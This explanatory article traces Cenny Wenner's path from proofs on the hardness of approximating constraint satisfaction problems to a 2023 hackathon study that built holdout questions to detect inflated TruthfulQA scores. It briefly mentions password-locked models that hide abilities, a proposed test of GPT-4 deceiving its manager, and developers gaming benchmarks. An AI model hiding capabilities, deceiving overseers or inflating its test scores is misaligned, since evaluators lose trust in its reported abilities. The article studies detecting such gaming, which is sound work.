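# Cenny Wenner: from theoretical computer science to AI safety research

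## Wenner's career in outline and the ideas his work relies on

Cenny Wenner is a computer scientist who earned his doctorate in Stockholm in 2014 and later turned to AI safety research. In his doctoral work in theoretical computer science, he proved limits on how close any fast algorithm can get to the best answer on some hard optimization problems. In his AI work, he studies the tests that researchers use to score large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and whether the scores overstate what the models can do.

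Wenner's earliest known publication is *Rule-based Logical Forms Extraction* (2007), an eight-page paper that he wrote alone. It appeared at a Nordic conference on computational linguistics in Tartu, Estonia, in May 2007. dblp's *Cenny Wenner*, his page in a large computer science bibliography, lists nothing more until 2012, when the doctoral papers begin. He wrote two of these alone and a third, on problems of putting items in order, with Per Austrin and Rajsekar Manokaran. In 2013 he published a journal article from a side project with Dror Fried, Solomon Eyal Shimony and Amit Benbassat on planning a route when some of the roads may be blocked. His thesis followed in 2014, and the journal version of the ordering paper in 2015.

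In 2023 he took part in a hackathon on evaluating AI models. In 2024 he was joint first author with Jacob Haimes of a paper from Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, on inflated test scores. Another bibliography page, csauthors.net's *Cenny Wenner*, lists the 2007 paper, the doctoral work and the 2024 paper under one author. Such databases can merge people who share a name, but this name is uncommon.

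### The doctorate

Wenner did his doctoral research in the Theory Group shared by KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Stockholm University. His advisers were Johan Håstad and Viggo Kann. Kann had been Håstad's student and received his doctorate from KTH in 1992, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Johan Torkel Håstad*.

KTH's *Approximation algorithms* describes a long-running project Håstad led there on how closely an efficient algorithm can approach the best solution of a problem that nobody knows how to solve exactly in reasonable time. Its members built algorithms to show what is possible and proved theorems to show what isn't. Wenner worked on the impossibility theorems. Public research money had kept the project going on a small scale, and a European Research Council grant enlarged it from 2009 to 2014, when most of Wenner's doctoral papers appeared.

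The defence took place at KTH. KTH's public announcement, *Extensions of Label Cover Techniques for Approximation Hardness of Constraint Satisfaction* (2014), scheduled it for 21 October 2014, with Irit Dinur of the Weizmann Institute in Israel as opponent, the outside expert who examines the candidate in public at a Swedish defence. Dinur was one of the strongest choices in the field. In 2005 she had found a new proof of the PCP theorem, on which most of this research rests. *On Dinur's proof of the PCP theorem* (math-stockholm.se, 2016) calls her proof "dramatically simpler".

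The project page lists "PhD, September 2014" beside Wenner's name, but October is the better date. The announcement gives the time to the quarter-hour, and math-stockholm.se's *Irit Dinur* (2014) shows that Dinur was due to lecture at KTH on 20 October, the day before.

The title also differs between sources. The announcement gives it as "Extensions of Label Cover Techniques for Approximation Hardness of Constraint Satisfaction", but a search for "wenner" on Dissertations.se returns two records, both titled "Label Cover Reductions for Unconditional Approximation Hardness of Constraint Satisfaction". One record opens with the same sentences as the announcement's abstract, and the other has a different abstract. Label Cover, named in both titles, is a constraint problem that serves as the starting point for many hardness proofs.

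These two records are almost certainly of the same thesis. Both appear in a search for Dinur's name on the index's Swedish-language sister site (Avhandlingar.se, *Sökning*), and dblp lists only one thesis, also as "Label Cover Reductions". So that is the title to use, and the one in the announcement was probably a working title.

Stockholm University awarded the degree. dblp lists it as the awarding university, and a second Avhandlingar.se search, for the university's department of Numerical Analysis and Computer Science, returns one of the two records. KTH hosted the defence and lists Wenner among the project's alumni, so readers could easily credit the degree to KTH by mistake. There may be two records because each university registered the thesis separately.

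### "Pesky unproven conjectures"

The short biographies printed with Wenner's journal articles are the closest thing to a statement of purpose from these years. In the one for his 2013 article in *Theory of Computing*, he gives his thesis topic as the hardness of approximating NP-hard optimization problems. He adds that he is particularly interested in where modern techniques get their leverage, and in "whether the area really needs pesky unproven conjectures".

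The best known of those conjectures is the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that one particular constraint problem is very hard to approximate. Brakensiek and Guruswami explain in *The Quest for Strong Inapproximability Results with Perfect Completeness* that, if the conjecture is true, one standard method gives the best guarantee any efficient algorithm can achieve on every constraint satisfaction problem. They also point out that this result does not cover collections of constraints that can all be satisfied at once.

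When Wenner was writing, nobody had proved the conjecture, so every theorem that relied on it was conditional. He expressed his doubt as a question, and the biography does not claim that the field can do without such conjectures. Still, the word "unconditional" in the thesis title shows that he was trying to work without them, since it means that the proofs need no such conjecture. Interpreting the proofs as limits on real algorithms still requires the usual assumption that P and NP, two classes of problems discussed below, are different.

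A second biography accompanied Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner's *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering-Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015), in Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*. It describes Wenner's interest in extending "PCP machinery" to problems that seem to resist it. It still calls Wenner a Ph.D. student, although the article came out in June 2015, eight months after the defence. The text was probably old, since the journal had received the paper in October 2013.

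### Constraints and the random baseline

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables and constraints on them. The aim here is to choose values that satisfy as many constraints as possible. Each constraint uses a rule, called a predicate, that determines which combinations of values satisfy it. A constraint's width is the number of variables it involves.

Parity constraints make a good example. Take six variables, *a* to *f*, each of which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints of width three:

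- *a* + *b* + *c* is odd
- *a* + *d* + *e* is odd
- *b* + *d* + *f* is odd
- *c* + *e* + *f* is even

No choice of values satisfies all four constraints. Every letter appears exactly twice in the list, so the four sums must add up to an even number, but the constraints require three odd sums and one even sum, which add up to an odd number. Setting *a* and *f* to 1 and every other letter to 0 satisfies all but the last constraint.

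Suppose someone picks the six values by tossing coins. Three bits can take eight combinations, four with an odd sum and four with an even sum, so each parity constraint has a one-in-two chance of being satisfied. On average, the coin tosses satisfy two of the four constraints.

The approximation factor compares a result like this with the best achievable one. If an assignment satisfies two constraints and the best possible assignment satisfies three, the factor is 2/3. A good result on a single instance may be luck, and Håstad (2008), in *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems*, defines the factor by the worst case over all inputs. For parity constraints, choosing values by coin toss guarantees a factor of 1/2, because random values satisfy half the constraints on average and the best assignment can at most satisfy all of them.

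The baseline depends on the predicate. In 3-Sat, the most studied CSP, each constraint involves three variables and rules out one of their eight possible combinations of values, so random values satisfy 7/8 of the constraints on average. An algorithm that guarantees 7/8 on 3-Sat therefore does no better than choosing random values. The same guarantee would be a major advance for parity constraints, since random values satisfy only half of them on average.

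### When nothing beats a random choice

P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. P and NP would then be the same class, but most computer scientists assume they are different.

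Most CSPs are NP-hard to solve exactly, so researchers look for decent approximations instead. For some predicates, even those are NP-hard to find. Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to distinguish parity systems where some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints from those where no choice satisfies noticeably more than half.

For example, suppose that 990 of every 1,000 constraints can be satisfied in the good kind of system, and at most 510 in the bad kind. An efficient algorithm with a guaranteed factor of 0.6, only slightly better than tossing coins, would satisfy at least 594 of every 1,000 constraints in a good system but at most 510 in a bad one. Counting the satisfied constraints would then reveal which kind of system it was. Since telling them apart is NP-hard, no such algorithm can exist unless P equals NP.

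A problem like this is called approximation resistant because no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a random choice. Austrin (2008), in a thesis from the same Stockholm group, applies the term to the predicate itself. Parity of width three is resistant, and so is 3-Sat, with a threshold of 7/8. Many predicates are not resistant. Håstad showed in another paper that some efficient algorithm always beats a random choice when every constraint involves only two variables. Much of Wenner's doctoral work is about which predicates are resistant.

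The difference between fully and almost satisfiable systems matters a lot for Wenner's results. If a parity system is fully satisfiable, Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving simultaneous equations by removing one unknown at a time, quickly finds a complete solution. The problem becomes hard only when a small share of the constraints must fail. "All satisfiable" and "99% satisfiable" can therefore be very different problems, and proving that the second is hard doesn't establish hardness for the first. Researchers still study this distinction. Bhangale and Zhang analyse a predicate that is resistant on almost satisfiable instances but not on fully satisfiable ones, and they count it among very few known examples.

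The "PCP machinery" mentioned in the second biography is the set of tools behind such proofs. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, a proof written so that a checker can read a few random bits and still catch most errors. Håstad's 3-Sat theorem provides one by converting any claim of a suitable kind into a list of 3-Sat constraints. If the claim is true, some choice of values satisfies every constraint, and that choice is the proof. If the claim is false, every choice violates nearly an eighth of the constraints. The checker picks one constraint at random and reads three bits. A false claim passes a single check with a probability of about 7/8, but it passes a hundred independent checks only about twice in a million.

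### Benchmarks, contamination and p-values

Wenner's later work also deals with scores, but these have to be measured, and no theorem limits how high they can go. Researchers score and compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it scores 60%, and researchers hope it would score about the same on other questions of the same sort.

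Data contamination undermines that hope. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also available. Suppose the model above memorised 50 of the 100 questions and their answers during training. It gets those 50 right, plus 60% of the other 50, so it scores 80% even though its ability hasn't changed.

The classic remedy is a holdout set, test data that comes from the same source as the public data but that a model's developers never see. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) stress in *Benchmark Inflation* that it needs both properties. A model whose public score is not inflated should score about equally on both sets because they share a source, and the holdout cannot have influenced the model because the developers never saw it. The model in the example would score 80% on the public questions and about 60% on the hidden ones, and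 the 20-point gap would expose the problem. Benchmark creators usually release all their data, so most benchmarks have no holdout. Haimes and colleagues wrote one after the benchmark's release, and then had to show that it was similar enough to the original data to serve as a holdout.

A model that can answer 60% of all questions of a given kind will often score 55% or 65% on a particular hundred of them by chance. Researchers use a p-value to judge whether a difference in scores is larger than chance would explain. They start from a null hypothesis, for instance that two sets of questions come from the same source. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 5% is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

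A p-value of 3% does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, and a high p-value does not show that the hypothesis is true. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time might give seven heads in ten tosses. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair would then be about 34%, far too high to reject it. With seventy heads in a hundred tosses, the p-value would be below one in 10,000. The coin is equally biased in both cases, but ten tosses are too few to show it.

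This second mistake is the main concern in the 2024 paper. Most scientists test a null hypothesis hoping to reject it, and the 5% rule limits how often they reject it when it is true. Haimes and colleagues hoped not to reject it. Their new questions passed if four separate tests all failed to reject a common source at the 5% level, but a weak test can easily miss a real difference. They concede that certainty about a common source is impossible and claim only that the two sets are "sufficiently indistinguishable", so a good deal depends on how well the four tests could detect a difference.

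## The doctoral results on the limits of approximation

In each of his main doctoral papers, Wenner took a limit that other researchers had derived from an unproven conjecture and tried to prove as much of it as he could assuming only that P and NP differ. The paper on ordering problems, written with Per Austrin and Rajsekar Manokaran, covers the problems that are easiest to state.

### Three ordering problems

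In an ordering CSP, a solution is an ordering of items, and the constraints concern their relative order. Three items, *a*, *b* and *c*, are enough to illustrate the main problems in the paper.

In Maximum Acyclic Subgraph, each constraint requires one item to come before another. Suppose the constraints are *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a*. They form a cycle, so no ordering satisfies all three, but the ordering *a*, *b*, *c* satisfies two. A random ordering satisfies each constraint half the time, so it satisfies an average of 1.5 of the three.

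In Maximum Betweenness, each constraint requires one item to lie between two others. Only two of the six orderings of *a*, *b* and *c* put *b* in the middle, so a random ordering satisfies a given constraint with probability one third. If three constraints on the same three items each require a different item in the middle, every ordering satisfies exactly one of them.

Austrin and colleagues introduced a third problem, Maximum Non-Betweenness, whose constraints each forbid an item from lying between two others. Four of the six orderings of three items keep a given item out of the middle, so a random ordering satisfies 2/3 of the constraints on average. If three constraints on the same three items each keep a different item out of the middle, every ordering satisfies exactly two of them.

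The table compares these baselines with the approximation factors that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can beat by any fixed margin.

| Problem | Random ordering | Earlier bound | Bound of Austrin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Acyclic Subgraph | 1/2 | 65/66 | 14/15 |
| Maximum Betweenness | 1/3 | 47/48 | 1/2 |
| Maximum Non-Betweenness | 2/3 | none | 2/3 |

The theorem closed the gap only for Non-Betweenness, which became the first ordering CSP proved approximation resistant without the Unique Games Conjecture. For Acyclic Subgraph, the theorem did not rule out an algorithm with a guarantee of 90%, although the best known algorithm beat 1/2 only by an amount that shrinks as the number of items grows. For Betweenness, guarantees between 1/3 and 1/2 remained open.

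Researchers already strongly suspected what the right answers were. Guruswami and colleagues had proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, every ordering CSP of bounded width is approximation resistant. But Austrin and colleagues considered the conjecture "very much open" and pointed to newer algorithms for Unique Games that had raised doubts about it.

They also studied constraints on many items at once. Their "Same Order" predicate requires two groups of *t* items to have the same internal order. A random ordering satisfies it with probability 1/*t*!, and they proved that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better. For two groups of three, that probability is one in six. This is a weak bound for six-item constraints in general, since a random ordering has only a one in 720 chance of satisfying a constraint that accepts a single ordering of six items.

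### How the proofs work

A hardness proof of this kind is a reduction. It converts instances of a problem already known to be hard, here Label Cover, into instances of the new problem, so that a good algorithm for the new problem would also solve Label Cover.

One way to build a Label Cover instance is to start from 3-Sat. Each 3-Sat variable gets a label of 0 or 1. Each 3-Sat constraint gets a label that is one of the seven combinations of values that satisfy it. A Label Cover constraint pairs a 3-Sat constraint with one of its variables and checks that the two labels agree on that variable's value. The 3-Sat constraint's label determines what the variable's label must be, and the map from the first to the second is called a projection.

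If some assignment satisfies the 3-Sat instance, the labels taken from it satisfy every Label Cover constraint. For the bad instances, the PCP theorem guarantees that at least a fixed share of the constraints fail. To widen the gap, one asks about many 3-Sat constraints at once, a step called parallel repetition. It is then NP-hard to distinguish Label Cover instances where every constraint can hold from instances where, say, at most one in a million can.

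For Non-Betweenness, the reduction goes as follows.

1. Replace each Label Cover variable with a table of items, one for every possible string of numbers from 0 to 9. A string has one entry for each label the variable could take, so three possible labels give 1,000 items.
2. Choose a way to write a label as an ordering. Label number two, for example, means sorting the strings by their second entry. Such an ordering is called a dictator, because one entry dictates where each string goes.
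3. Add constraints that test whether the tables are dictators with matching labels. Each constraint takes a random string *x* from a table with the smaller label set and a random string *y* from a table with the larger one. It then forms a third string *z* by adding to each entry of *y* the entry of *x* that the projection assigns to it, keeping only the last digit. The constraint forbids *z* from lying between *x* and *y*.

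Dictators with matching labels pass this dictatorship test almost every time, because the last digit of a sum never falls strictly between the two digits added. If the relevant entries of *x* and *y* are 3 and 4, the entry of *z* is 7, which is above both. If they are 7 and 8, the entry of *z* is 5, the last digit of 15, which is below both. Ties can cause failures, but they become rare when the proof uses a much larger range than 0 to 9. The actual test also changes a few entries at random, which causes another small share of the constraints to fail.

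The converse is the harder half. Austrin and colleagues had to show that any ordering that beats 2/3 depends heavily on a few entries, because those entries could then supply labels for the original Label Cover instance. A bad instance has no good labels, so *x* behaves almost as if it had been drawn independently of *y* and *z*.

Existing tools for this step assumed that each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, but an item in an ordering can take as many positions as there are items. The authors therefore cut each table's ordering into a fixed number of consecutive buckets and tracked only which bucket each string landed in. The random changes to the entries make it unlikely that two strings in a constraint land in overlapping buckets, so the bucketing loses very little.

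The test still had a loophole, because *x* always comes from a table with the smaller label set. An ordering that puts all items from such tables in the middle and scatters the rest at random on both sides satisfies 3/4 of the constraints without any information about the labels. Mixing three versions of the test, with the string from the smaller table in a different position each time, closed the loophole. In a bad instance, the mixture looks like the three-item example above, where exactly one item is in the middle and every ordering satisfies two constraints out of three.

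In their Betweenness test, each entry of *x* is either below or above the whole range, and each entry of *z* is one step from that of *y*, in the direction of *x*. In a bad instance, *x* is again nearly independent, and *y* and *z* are interchangeable. At most one of them can lie between *x* and the other, so no ordering satisfies noticeably more than 1/2 of the constraints. A better analysis of the same test could not lower this bound to 1/3, because putting every *x* item first satisfies about half of the constraints.

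For Acyclic Subgraph, the authors converted the Non-Betweenness instances with a small gadget that adds two new items, *a* and *b*, and replaces each constraint "*z* is not between *x* and *y*" with six simple ones: *b* before *x*, *x* before *a*, *a* before *z*, *z* before *b*, *b* before *y*, and *y* before *a*. If *z* comes before or after both *x* and *y*, the new items can be placed so that five of the six hold. If *z* is between them, at most four can hold.

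A good instance therefore reaches almost 5/6, or 15/18. A bad one satisfies five of the six constraints in two thirds of its gadgets and four of the six in the rest, or 14/18 overall. The ratio is 14/15. This hardness result is also weaker than those for the other two problems, since even the best ordering of a good instance violates about a sixth of the constraints.

### Parity with one more accepted combination

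Nearly all of the constraints in the hard Non-Betweenness instances can hold at once, but perhaps not all. Parity constraints are hard only in this almost satisfiable case, because Gaussian elimination solves fully satisfiable systems. It can, for example, cancel *a* by adding "*a* + *b* + *c* is odd" to "*a* + *d* + *e* is odd", which leaves "*b* + *c* + *d* + *e* is even".

If the predicate accepts one more combination, such as 000 in addition to every odd sum on three bits, the constraint is no longer an equation. Elimination then fails because it cannot add constraints together to cancel variables, but other methods might still work. They fail for 3-Sat, for example, whose predicate accepts all the odd combinations and three more. Håstad had shown that 3-Sat is resistant even on fully satisfiable instances.

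O'Donnell and Wu proved that every predicate of width three that strictly contains parity (accepts everything parity accepts and more) is resistant on fully satisfiable instances. Sangxia Huang extended this to all larger widths. Both results relied on the d-to-1 Conjecture, another unproven statement about Label Cover. Wenner's *Circumventing d-to-1 for Approximation Resistance of Satisfiable Predicates Strictly Containing Parity* (2013) proved the result for width four and above, assuming only that P and NP differ.

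Håstad's original test for parity shows where the conjecture came in. Dictators pass the test, but so does a table that assigns each string of bits the parity of all its bits, and such a table encodes no label. Håstad therefore added noise. If the test flips 1% of the bits at random, a dictator's value changes only 1% of the time, while the parity of 1,000 bits becomes almost random. However, the noise makes even the intended solution violate a few constraints, so the proof covers only instances that are almost satisfiable.

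O'Donnell and Wu got a similar effect from the extra accepted combination. Under odd parity of width four, any three bits determine the fourth. If the predicate also accepts 0000, three zeros can be followed by either 0 or 1. A test that occasionally uses 0000 is therefore slightly unpredictable, but the intended solution still satisfies every constraint.

However, their analysis weakened as more of the larger labels projected to the same smaller label. The number that do so is *d*, the degree of the projection. In the construction Wenner used, each round of parallel repetition multiplies *d* by five, so ten rounds bring it to nearly ten million. Making Label Cover hard enough for the proof takes many rounds, but each round increases *d*, which weakens the analysis and makes still more rounds necessary. The d-to-1 Conjecture would remove this problem, because under it Label Cover stays just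 as hard with *d* fixed.

In the closely related Unique Games Conjecture, *d* equals 1, so each label on one side of a constraint matches exactly one on the other. Fully satisfiable instances are then easy to solve by guessing a label for one variable, following the constraints from variable to variable, and trying another label if a contradiction appears. The conjecture is therefore that it is NP-hard to distinguish almost satisfiable instances from those where almost no constraints can hold at once.

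Wenner started instead from Smooth Label Cover, a variant that Khot had introduced and shown to be NP-hard. Each new label is a list of, say, 100 old labels. A constraint applies the projection to one randomly chosen entry of the list and compares the other 99 exactly. Two different lists can look alike only if they differ in a single entry and the constraint picks that entry, which happens with probability at most 1%.

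This helped because Wenner's proof that the unpredictability in his test did not fade as *d* grew worked only for noise that changes all the entries in a group, meaning those with the same projection, together. Such noise may barely affect a table that depends on many entries from one group. In a smooth instance, the entries that matter usually belong to different groups, so he could replace the group noise with ordinary independent noise. He also extended a theorem of Mossel's so that the last part of the analysis, often considered the hardest, no longer depended on *d* either.

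The restriction to width four and above arises because Wenner's method needs each remaining bit to be 0 and 1 equally often once the first bit is known. With four bits and a first bit of 0, the test can balance 0000 with 0111. With three bits, the accepted combinations starting with 0 are 000, 001 and 010. Using 000 makes the other bits 0 more often than 1, and leaving it out removes the unpredictability that the method also needs.

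Wenner called width three "arguably the most interesting case", and Håstad settled it in a parallel paper. Håstad's proof stays closer to O'Donnell and Wu's test, but the size of its instances involves a tower of exponentials, although this is still a constant. Together, the two papers prove the whole theorem without assuming the d-to-1 Conjecture.

### Useless predicates and the ban on negation

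Austrin and Håstad, in *On the Usefulness of Predicates*, formalized the idea of settling for easier constraints when one cannot satisfy enough of the original ones. Suppose some assignment satisfies almost all constraints under a predicate *P*, and let *Q* be another rule on the same variables, which may give partial credit. *P* is useful for *Q* if an efficient algorithm can always use the promise about *P* to beat the random average for *Q* by a fixed margin. *P* is useless if it is useful for no *Q*, assuming the complexity classes P and NP differ.

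Uselessness is a stronger property than approximation resistance, which is the special case where *Q* is *P* itself. Parity of width three is useless, so even if 99.9% of the parity constraints can hold at once, an efficient algorithm cannot reliably use that promise to beat 7/8 under the much easier rule "at least one of the three is 1". Håstad's proof for parity established this stronger property before it had a name, and Wenner's proof also establishes it for the predicates in his 2013 paper.

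All of this assumes that constraints may negate variables. Without negation, some problems become trivial. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies every 3-Sat constraint and every odd-parity constraint of odd width, and setting every variable to 0 satisfies every even-parity constraint. The baseline therefore has to allow biased coins, with the best bias for each rule.

That leaves odd parity of even width, starting with four. If each of four variables is 1 with probability *p*, the chance of an odd sum is (1 − (1 − 2*p*)⁴)/2, which never exceeds one half. A fair coin is therefore still the best choice, and it is meaningful to ask whether the predicate is useless. Austrin and Håstad showed that it is, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. They were surprised to need the conjecture, and wrote that an NP-hardness proof seemed to require new techniques.

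The difficulty comes from relying on a trick called folding, which Wenner's 2013 proof also uses. The test negates certain variables so that every table contains equally many zeros and ones, which makes several troublesome terms in the analysis vanish. When the constraints cannot negate variables, a table may contain mostly zeros or mostly ones, and those terms remain.

In *Parity is Positively Useless*, Wenner (2014) proved uselessness in this setting without assuming the conjecture. "Positively" means without negation. The paper's keywords include "smoothness" and "multilayer", which suggests that he combined the smooth instances from his earlier paper with a version of Label Cover that has more than two layers of variables.

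### Later use and the proofs of 2026

Huang (2014) used Wenner's techniques to avoid the d-to-1 Conjecture in a more extreme case. He combined them with a method of Siu On Chan's to find a predicate that is resistant on fully satisfiable instances and accepts only about 2^(*c*∛*m*) of the 2^*m* combinations of *m* bits, where *c* is a constant. When *m* is large, an efficient algorithm may therefore satisfy almost none of the constraints even though some assignment satisfies them all.

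Two of the ordering bounds have since been improved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. Together with the older theorem of Guruswami and colleagues, the proof implies that every ordering CSP of bounded width is approximation resistant. This lowers the bound for Acyclic Subgraph from 14/15 to 1/2 and the bound for Betweenness from 1/2 to 1/3, closing both gaps in the table. The Non-Betweenness bound was already the best possible. Austrin and Håstad's result on odd parity without negation also no longer depends on a conjecture, which gives a second way to prove Wenner's 2014 theorem.

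The parity theorem of 2013 concerns fully satisfiable instances, which the Unique Games Conjecture does not cover. But a proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, the case of the d-to-1 Conjecture where *d* is 4, appeared in September 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students posted their 95-page manuscript early after hearing that OpenAI might soon announce a proof of Unique Games. OpenAI's October release also included the stronger 2-to-1 result.

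O'Donnell and Wu's argument and Huang's extension of it both work with any fixed *d*, so the 4-to-1 theorem makes them unconditional. Wenner and Håstad had reached the same conclusion without that theorem more than a decade earlier.

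## The move to AI safety and the 2023 evaluations hackathon

Searches for Wenner's name found no page linking him to a job, a company or an AI safety group between his doctoral defence in October 2014 and November 2023, though such pages may exist.

His name next appears on *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, a report he wrote with Jacob Haimes, Lucie Philippon and Alice Rigg for a weekend hackathon in November 2023. The title page lists Philippon's affiliation as EffiSciences, a French organisation, and describes the other three as independent. The code is in a GitHub account called "cwenner", so Wenner presumably hosted it, but the report does not otherwise specify each person's contribution.

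### Apart Research and the team

Apart Research ran the weekend hackathon, which was about evaluating AI models. It uses such events to find people for AI safety research, and describes them as a way for experienced scientists and engineers to try the field without interrupting their careers. In 2023, the next step for a promising team was a fellowship, with mentoring and help towards a publication. In late 2024, Apart added the Studio, a stage of a few weeks between the hackathon and the fellowship. By its own count, Apart held 17 hackathons in 2023, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects, and had 24 fellows.

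Haimes came from engineering. *Jacob Haimes Resume* (2025) lists degrees in mechanical engineering and computational modelling from the University of Colorado, and an information systems job at a health-care company, which he held until January 2024. He started podcasting about AI only in October 2023, and joined Apart as a research project manager in February 2024.

He also recorded the team's meetings and released them as podcast episodes. According to the notes for Into AI Safety's *HACKATHON*, the team considered extending earlier work on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They also considered "retroactive holdout datasets", which became the project. The notes do not name the person who suggested this idea.

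The topic was a little unusual for the event. *Ideas for the Evals Hackathon*, which Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Balesni apparently wrote for this hackathon, mostly suggested projects about how models behave, such as testing whether a lie detector would catch GPT-4 deceiving its manager about an insider tip. None of the suggestions concerned developers who game benchmarks.

### Gaming a test by accident

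Haimes and colleagues expected governments to write safety tests into regulation, which would give developers a reason to tune their models to the tests. Volkswagen had similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Haimes and colleagues pointed out that some testers, including OpenAI, already kept parts of their methods secret to prevent such tuning. Public benchmarks lack this protection, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, ran a popular leaderboard that rewarded high benchmark scores with publicity.

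The report defines gaming as pushing a model towards high scores without improving the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. Volkswagen gamed its emissions tests on purpose, but the report focuses more on what it calls implicit gaming, where developers do it unintentionally. A developer might train on web text that happens to include the benchmark's questions, or build on an older model that someone else trained on them. Trying several model designs and keeping the one with the best score can have the same effect, as can collecting human feedback on similar questions.

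The line between accidental and intentional gaming is blurry, and the report draws it inconsistently. It first counts the selection of a model's architecture and parameters as implicit gaming, but later lists tuning against the benchmark among the "more intentional causes". This doesn't affect the experiment, which could not have separated the two, because a model that has seen the questions gets the same inflated score whether or not its developer meant to show them to it.

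The team needed a holdout set to detect gaming of either kind. The benchmark they chose had none, so they tried to write one. They would then compare an older and a newer model on both sets. If the newer model had improved much more on the public questions than on the new ones, that would suggest gaming.

### TruthfulQA and two substitutes

The benchmark was TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, which tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. It has 817 questions, according to AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford page on the benchmark. The team used only the 100 questions in the Misconceptions category. One is about what happens if you eat turkey meat. The correct option is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong ones include the widespread belief that turkey makes people drowsy.

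Such questions are usually scored by computing how likely the model is to produce each option and counting the most likely one as its answer. Outsiders could not access those probabilities for the newer chat models, so the team showed each model the options and asked it to choose one. If the model failed to name a valid option even after the team reformatted the list, the team counted the answer as wrong. These scores may differ from published TruthfulQA scores, but the team used the same format for the old and new questions, so the comparison is still fair.

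The first new set, WithheldQA-craft, contains 24 questions that the team wrote by hand. They took misconceptions from a Wikipedia list and an infographic, checked the correct answers against several reputable sources, and imitated TruthfulQA's style.

GPT-4 wrote the second set, WithheldQA-gen. The team repeatedly gave the model five random TruthfulQA questions and asked it to continue the list. They discarded questions that did not have exactly one correct answer or that closely resembled existing ones, then screened the rest for accuracy, which left 99 questions.

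They then calibrated this set against davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. They say the model came out before TruthfulQA, so its score on that benchmark cannot be the result of gaming. They dropped 27 questions at random, choosing from either those davinci-002 had answered correctly or those it had got wrong, until it scored 36% on the new set, the same as on TruthfulQA.

The adjustment was large. Davinci-002 scored 36% on the remaining 72 questions, or 26 correct answers. If it answered all 27 dropped questions correctly, its score on the full 99 was 54%, and if it answered them all wrong, 26%. In either case, its score on the uncalibrated set differed from its TruthfulQA score by about ten points or more.

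### The scores

The team tested four OpenAI models on all three sets.

| Model | TruthfulQA Misconceptions (100 questions) | Handwritten (24) | Generated (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93% | 75% | 93% |

The newest GPT-4 scored equally well on the public and the generated questions, but 18 points lower on the handwritten ones. Haimes and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed TruthfulQA, because the gap was "not statistically significant". They called the results preliminary and the conclusion weak, and warned that a larger dataset might reveal a meaningful difference.

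GPT-4's score of 93% on both question sets doesn't rule out an inflated TruthfulQA score. GPT-3.5 scored 24 points higher on the generated questions than on TruthfulQA, so they were much easier for that model, despite the calibration. If they were also easier for GPT-4, it should have scored higher on them too. Its equal scores could mean that its TruthfulQA score was inflated or that it was close to the maximum on both sets, and the table doesn't show which.

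Calibrating on davinci-002 could not have prevented this problem. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, like the one about turkey, so a model that scores 36% may be guessing most of the time. Such a model will get similar scores on two question sets even if one is much harder for a model that knows the subject.

GPT-4 may also do well on the generated set because it wrote the questions, and a model is unlikely to write many questions about misconceptions absent from its training data. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored only 65% on the same questions, far below GPT-3.5. This fits the suspicion that the questions suit OpenAI's models, although Claude may also have lost points for answers in the wrong format.

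### How unlikely is an 18-point gap?

The claim about statistical significance matters most for the handwritten set, which is the better test. The report does not name the significance test used, but the scores are enough to run a standard one. The following calculation is not in the report.

The November GPT-4 got 93 of 100 TruthfulQA questions right and 18 of 24 handwritten ones, so it made seven errors on the first set and six on the second. Fisher's exact test starts from the null hypothesis that the two sets were equally hard for the model. In that case, the 13 errors are scattered at random over all 124 questions, and the handwritten set should get two or three of them. The probability that it gets six or more is

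P(*X* ≥ 6) = Σ C(24, *k*) · C(100, 13 − *k*) / C(124, 13), summed over *k* from 6 to 13,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to about 1.9%. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives the same figure because there are none.

The gap is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, contrary to the report. The authors may have used a less powerful test or judged informally that 24 questions were too few.

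The March version of GPT-4 also had an 18-point gap, but its score on the handwritten set contains an error. No number of correct answers out of 24 gives 68%, since 16 is 67% and 17 is 71%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 4% with 16 correct answers and about 12% with 17, so whether the gap is significant depends on a single question.

The test shows that the handwritten questions were probably harder for GPT-4 than the public ones, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 gamed TruthfulQA. GPT-4 may have seen the public questions in training, but the handwritten ones may also have been harder to begin with, or some of their official answers may have been debatable. A few such questions would be enough to explain most of the gap, since four more correct answers would have raised GPT-4's score on the handwritten set to 92% and almost closed it.

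### Whether the sets matched

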